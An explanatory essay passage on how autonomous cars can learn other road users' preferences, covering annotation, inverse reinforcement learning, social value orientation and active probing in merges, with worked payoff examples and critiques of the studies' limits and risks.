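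### Is it enough to ask people off the road?

There is a good case that cars can learn enough about road users' preferences without asking them on the road. Road users most want not to be hit, which is clear without a query, and traffic law already covers many of their other wishes. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Over 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo estimates that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury. If cars can achieve this without querying strangers on the road, such queries would have to offer a large benefit to justify any added danger.

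But these figures count crashes and injuries, and most of the driving the stranger might object to causes neither. A car that cuts in or hesitates at every crossing can annoy thousands of people without appearing in the statistics. The crash-rate comparison on Waymo's safety site also uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so it is little help in judging a motorway merge.

The events of November 2026 show that off-road testing can also miss serious problems, because a simulator can leave out situations that matter. Besides the freeway ban, Waymo had to recall its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person was directing traffic. Three months earlier, it had used a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language models help the car understand. In these cases someone was already telling the car what to do, so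 asking more people about their preferences would probably not have helped.

Automatic judges may also share the faults of the system they judge. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework", but it builds the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model is wrong about how a close merge feels to the other driver, all three could make the same mistake. Even a few hundred independent human answers would be a useful check.

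An operator could test whether annotators are good enough substitutes for road users by having volunteers play the other driver in a driving simulator. The volunteers would experience pairs of merges and choose between them, while annotators judged the same pairs from recordings. If the annotators predicted the volunteers' choices about as well as other volunteers did, there would be little reason to ask anyone but the annotators. With 400 independent choices, the standard error of the annotators' accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Active selection could also be useful here, because the volunteers can stop to answer and the near misses are only simulated.

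## Inferring road users' preferences from what they do

Road users can rarely answer a vehicle's questions, but the way they move is evidence of what they want. A pedestrian who lets a small gap in traffic go by and waits four seconds for a larger one shows that the extra room is worth at least four seconds to them. A vehicle can collect this evidence without interrupting anyone. It can learn more by choosing its own movements to draw out revealing reactions, but this is much harder to justify.

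### Learning from recorded encounters

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the path someone took as a choice from all the paths they could have taken. With a reward that is again a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, the chance that the person takes path $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot \Phi(\xi')}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a huge number of options instead of two. Nobody can list every possible path, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a sample of them. Its algorithm compares the features of the paths people took with those the current weights predict, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. If drivers leave larger gaps than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on distance. The method needs no annotators, and the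 data are plentiful. The public recordings of a US highway that the paper uses cover nearly 3,000 vehicles.

Alozi and Hussein (2024), in *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?*, searched 1,492 hours of recorded autonomous vehicle trips in the United States for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, leaving out those in which a test driver intervened. They learned reward functions for five kinds of encounter, including crossings and turns. Simulations based on these reward functions predicted evasive actions with 81% to 84% accuracy when the person and the vehicle were moving in the same or opposite directions. For crossings and turns, the average error in safety measures was 12% to 17%.

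The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how often people took evasive action. If 80% of encounters passed without any, a model that always predicted "none" would be right 80% of the time. The reward functions suggested that cyclists are less cautious around autonomous vehicles than pedestrians are. Alozi and Hussein found that the vehicles usually slowed down and left enough room, but sometimes behaved inconsistently, which led people to make risky evasive moves. A swerve is useful feedback because it shows that someone found the situation unsafe, but a cyclist who rides on calmly may still have wanted more room.

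### How much a driver weighs others' interests

When a driver brakes to let someone turn, a reward function that covers only the driver's own speed and safety can't easily explain it. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person weighs someone else's outcome against their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$:

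$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they are purely altruistic. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose that braking for a turning car lowers an oncoming driver's reward by 1 and raises the turning driver's by 3. The oncoming driver will brake if $3\sin\varphi > \cos\varphi$, which holds from about 18° to 90°.

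The system estimates the angle by predicting what the driver would do at each of many angles and comparing the predictions with what the driver does. The closer the match, the more probable the angle. The predictions come from a game in which every driver responds as well as possible to all the others, with reward functions learned from recorded traffic.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded merges into congested highway traffic. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Assuming that drivers respond to one another but are all egoistic reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them ($p < 0.002$).

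The angle improves predictions, but it may not describe a lasting trait. In one of the merges, the driver in the target lane appeared egoistic after two seconds and more prosocial after five, when they dropped back to open a gap. Once the other car was in, they closed up and appeared egoistic again. A person's values probably don't change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate seems closer to a description of how willing the driver is to make room at that moment. It also doesn't show how the driver would like to be treated, since a very generous driver may still hate it when people cut in.

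### When watching teaches nothing

Schwarting and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle can estimate another driver's orientation only while the two vehicles really affect each other. In a simulated merge, they gave the other driver an angle of 80°, which is nearly pure altruism. The estimate was vague and inaccurate while the vehicles barely interacted. It quickly settled near the true value when the autonomous vehicle approached the end of its lane and needed a gap, then drifted away again after the merge.

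A cautious vehicle can go indefinitely without learning whether other drivers would let it in. If it always drops back and merges behind, generous and selfish drivers both keep going. Their behaviour is equally probable under every candidate orientation, so Bayes' rule leaves the vehicle's belief unchanged. At the next step, it has the same belief and makes the same cautious choice.

More recordings of the same policy don't solve this, because the missing situations never occur in them. The vehicles Alozi and Hussein studied mostly gave people plenty of room, so the recordings probably contain little evidence about how people respond to having less.

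### Edging in to see the reaction

Human drivers solve this problem by edging towards the next lane and watching what happens. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a car a reason to do the same. This is active information gathering, in which a physical action takes the place of a question. In Sadigh's thesis, the car's reward at each step is

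$$r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\right]$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ covers progress and safety, $H(b_t)$ is the entropy of the car's belief about the other driver, and $\lambda$ sets how much information is worth. The car plans in three stages:

1. It considers a short sequence of its own actions and predicts how each type of driver would react. The prediction assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and responds in the way that is best for them.
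2. It calculates how much those reactions would narrow its belief, and adjusts the sequence to increase the total reward.
3. It starts to carry out the plan, observes the driver's real reaction, updates its belief and plans again.

The researchers tried to find out whether a driver was attentive or distracted. They modelled a distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. The planner produced three recognisable probes that nobody had programmed: nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection.

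#### The study with drivers

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some drives they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. An autonomous car either probed their reactions or just avoided collisions and updated its estimate of their attentiveness from the driving it observed. When it probed, it assigned a higher probability of being attentive to attentive drivers than to distracted ones. Without probing, it had less evidence to distinguish them because both kinds of driver behaved similarly.

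The car also changed its behaviour after detecting the driver's reaction. When the driver was distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection.

All the differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$), but the analysis appears to have counted many moments from the same eight people as separate data. More importantly, the comparison car hardly interacted with the driver. The study therefore shows that interaction is informative, but a car that nudged at random might have learned as much. The study also measured attention, which affects how people react but is not a preference.

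Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the work to drivers' intentions and found that active estimation also made the car more efficient. In one simulation described in Sadigh's thesis, the car tests whether a driver wants to merge by slowing slightly and shifting aside to make room. A driver who wants to merge then starts to move over, and completes the merge sooner than if the car had only watched. The most informative action here is also courteous, even though the car's reward gives it no incentive to help.

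### A merge in numbers

In *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022) reduce the problem to a small game. A car is trying to merge, and the driver in the next lane can yield or stay ahead. Each cell below lists the merging car's payoff first and the other driver's second.

| Merging car's action | Other driver yields | Other driver stays ahead |
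|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 3, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Merge behind | 0, −2 | 1, 3 |
| Probe | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

A probe could be a nudge towards the lane or just a turn signal. The other driver has an altruism coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and acts to maximize

$$(1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{own}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{merging car}}$$

This serves the same purpose as Schwarting's angle, except that it leaves out competitive drivers. If the car tries to merge ahead, yielding is worth $-2(1-\alpha) + 3\alpha = 5\alpha - 2$ to the other driver, and staying ahead is worth $3(1-\alpha) - 10\alpha = 3 - 13\alpha$. The driver yields if

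$$5\alpha - 2 > 3 - 13\alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha > \tfrac{5}{18} \approx 0.28$$

If the car probes, yielding is worth $2\alpha$ and staying ahead is worth $3 - 4\alpha$, so the driver yields if $\alpha > \frac12$. The threshold is higher because ignoring a probe disadvantages the merging car much less than blocking a merge does. If the car merges behind, the driver would yield only if $\alpha > \frac54$, which is impossible, so every driver stays ahead and the car learns nothing about $\alpha$.

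Suppose the car starts with a uniform belief about $\alpha$. Merging ahead succeeds with probability 13/18, so its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{13}{18} \times 3 + \tfrac{5}{18} \times (-10) \approx -0.61$$

Probing has an expected payoff of $\frac12 \times 2 - \frac12 \times 1 = 0.5$, and merging behind has a payoff of 1. A car that considers only its immediate payoff therefore merges behind, even though nearly three-quarters of the drivers in its belief would have let it in.

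#### When to stop exploring

Adding information gain makes the probe worth 1.19 when $\lambda = 1$, so the car tries it. Geary and colleagues object that information gain rewards certainty for its own sake. In another of their examples, the car already knows it can get the highest payoff in the game. The information gain from a further test still rises from 0.45 to 0.60, though the result would be useless. They say that a reward for exploring has "information sufficiency" if it dies away once more information would no longer help.

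Their alternative, expected reward gain, measures how much an observation changes the payoffs the car expects:

$$J = \lambda\,\left|F(b_{t+1}) - F(b_t)\right|, \qquad F(b) = \sum_a \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim b}\left[R(a, \alpha)\right]$$

$R(a, \alpha)$ is the car's payoff from action $a$ when the other driver has altruism $\alpha$. In the example with the useless test, this score falls from 1.25 to 0.41. The score also has the same units as the payoffs, so $\lambda$ doesn't have to convert information into reward.

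The table below applies each score to the merge game, with $\lambda = 1$ and reactions that the car can read perfectly. The last column adds the expected value of information for the car's next decision.

| Action | Payoff only | With information gain | With expected reward gain | With value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: merge ahead | −0.61 | −0.02 | 5.44 | 0.83 |
| At the start: merge behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
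| At the start: probe | 0.50 | 1.19 | 5.61 | 1.50 |
| After a refused probe: merge ahead | −4.22 | −3.54 | 2.20 | −3.33 |
| After a refused probe: merge behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After a refused probe: probe again | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

All three ways of valuing information make the car probe first and merge ahead if the driver yields. If the driver refuses, information gain and the value of information make the car merge behind. Expected reward gain makes it try to merge ahead anyway, despite a 56% chance that the driver will block it, which carries a penalty of 10.

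The absolute value in the formula causes this. Discovering that a merge would be disastrous changes the expected payoffs greatly, so the car counts the discovery as a gain even when it has to attempt the merge to find out. If the payoffs of successive actions add up, the car averages 2.5 when it merges behind after a refusal and only 0.17 when it tries to merge ahead first. It would have got 1 by never exploring. In this game, expected reward gain is a worse guide than the ordinary value of information, although it does shrink as information becomes less useful.

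#### Results in simulation

Geary and colleagues then simulated the merge with moving cars. The merging car had to infer the other driver's choice gradually from how the other car moved.

| What the car maximizes | Selfish driver ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Altruistic driver ($\alpha = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff only | Merges behind immediately | Merges behind immediately |
| Payoff and information gain | Probes, then merges behind | Probes, and merges behind although the driver gives way |
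| Payoff and expected reward gain | Probes, tries to merge ahead, probes again, then merges behind | Probes for longer, then merges ahead |

The researchers count the last row as a success because the car explored every possibility and reached its best outcome with the altruistic driver, but doing so meant trying to cut in front of a driver who had already refused. The failure of information gain with the altruistic driver is probably specific to how the simulated car interprets movements, because when reactions are perfectly clear, one yield is enough to make merging ahead the best action.

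No human drivers took part. A program drove the other car according to the merging car's model of the other driver, and the researchers set the payoffs by hand. The simulations show how the formulas behave, but not whether a nudge reveals a real driver's altruism.

### Taking advantage of generous drivers

The merging car in this game maximizes only its own payoff. When it identifies a driver as altruistic and merges ahead, it gets 3 and the driver gets −2, for a total of 1. Merging behind would have given a total of 4, so exploiting the driver's altruism leaves the pair worse off overall.

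Suppose instead that the car gave the other driver's payoff at least 40% as much weight as its own. Merging behind would then be at least as good as any alternative, however altruistic the driver was. Probing would gain the car nothing, because no reaction could change its decision. So the case for probing in this game depends partly on the car giving the other driver's payoff less weight than that.

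This result depends on the payoffs. If the car were about to run out of lane and block traffic, merging ahead might be better for everyone, and it would make sense to find out which drivers are willing to let it in. A designer should decide how much weight to give the other driver's interests before working out what the car needs to learn about them.

### What can go wrong with a probe

#### Risk

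A probe puts extra risk on someone who never agreed to it, and adding information to the reward lets the car accept that risk in exchange for information. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, $\lambda$ is 1, and a probe is certain to show which of two equally likely types a driver is. The information adds 0.69 to the reward, so the car would accept an extra collision risk of up to about 1 in 1,400. Raising the penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. In her experiments, Sadigh found that the car's ordinary reward for safety and progress was not enough to stop it, in some cases, from coming dangerously close to the other vehicle or even hitting it.

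Braking is an especially doubtful probe. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of incidents in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they didn't expect. The test is meant to identify distracted drivers, who are also the least able to react in time.

A fixed limit would be safer than a penalty. The designer could allow a probe only if the car could still avoid a collision when the other driver doesn't react. This would rule out braking in front of someone following closely, but allow a turn signal or a small shift within the lane. Those probes are weaker, but a car can make them earlier and watch the response for longer.

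#### Ambiguous reactions

Suppose a car nudges towards a lane and a driver in that lane keeps their speed. In Sadigh and colleagues' model, this suggests that the driver is distracted, and in Geary and colleagues' model, that the driver is selfish. It could also mean that a lorry is too close behind for them to brake.

For example, suppose 60% of drivers are considerate, 30% are selfish and 10% are distracted, and that their probabilities of keeping their speed after a nudge are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively. If a driver keeps their speed, there is a 56% chance that they are selfish and a 19% chance that they are distracted. If the car's model leaves out distraction, the estimated chance that they are selfish rises to 69%. The omission makes little difference to the merge, since the car should drop back in either case. It matters more if the developer uses thousands of such reactions to learn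 what people want, because the result will overestimate how selfish people are.

Yielding is also ambiguous, because someone may brake out of courtesy or for fear of a crash. A car that records both as willingness to yield will learn that it can get people to yield by frightening them.

#### Two leaders

Geary's game assumes that the merging car leads and the other driver responds. But the other driver may expect to lead and the merging car to give way. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) calls this "conflict". In its simulated lane changes, two cars that both tried to lead almost always failed to finish safely, and when each waited for the other, neither reached its goal.

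They also had 11 people drive a simulated car alongside an automated one, and collected more than 1,400 trajectories. When a participant was told to drive as if in a rush and the automated car was programmed to be aggressive, the two cars crashed.

The 2022 method partly addresses this. If the car estimates that the other driver's altruism is below 0.5, it allows for the possibility that they will act as leader. In simulation, the car then probed before merging and gave way to a driver who took the lead. This protects the car from one wrong assumption, but the car still has to infer the driver's altruism correctly from an ambiguous reaction.

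#### People who learn how the car behaves

In another part of the 2020 experiment, Geary and colleagues told participants before each merge how aggressive or passive the automated car would be compared with them, although it always behaved passively. Participants merged behind the car when told it would be more aggressive, and ahead of it when told it would be more passive. Each person saw each message only once, but the result suggests that a vehicle's reputation can change how people drive around it.

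If drivers learn that a car backs off whenever they hold their speed, even considerate drivers have a reason to hold it. The car will then classify them as selfish and back off more readily next time. Sadigh and colleagues note the opposite possibility, that a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when probed. In both cases, the car's own behaviour partly determines its estimate of the driver. An operator could check for this by comparing drivers' reactions in towns where the cars have driven for years with those in towns where the cars are new.

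The influence can also be deliberate. In another of Sadigh's experiments, with ten drivers, the planner's reward included slowing the person down, and the car did this by merging in front of them. A method that predicts people's reactions to understand them can just as easily use those predictions to influence what they do.

### Getting more from ordinary driving

A fleet may not need to probe each driver it meets. Its ordinary merges already vary in timing and distance, so drivers' reactions across many encounters could show how willing they usually are to make room. In the merge game, merging ahead is better than merging behind once the car is more than 85% sure that the driver will yield. If records showed that 90% of drivers yield in a certain situation, the car could choose to merge ahead without probing, although it would still be wrong about one driver in ten.

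If the cars merge closely only in heavy traffic, the data will mix the effect of a small gap with the effect of congestion. Small random changes in timing, well within the range of normal driving, would help separate the two. These changes are still experiments on strangers, but they expose people to nothing beyond an ordinary merge.

Simulated traffic that reacts to the car, like Waymo's, could show how often a probe leads to a near miss. But simulated drivers react only as their model predicts, so they can't show whether a nudge would feel like bullying to a real person. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed. Researchers could test this with volunteers in a driving simulator by comparing chosen probes, random nudges and ordinary merges, and asking after each one how the volunteers would have liked the car to behave.
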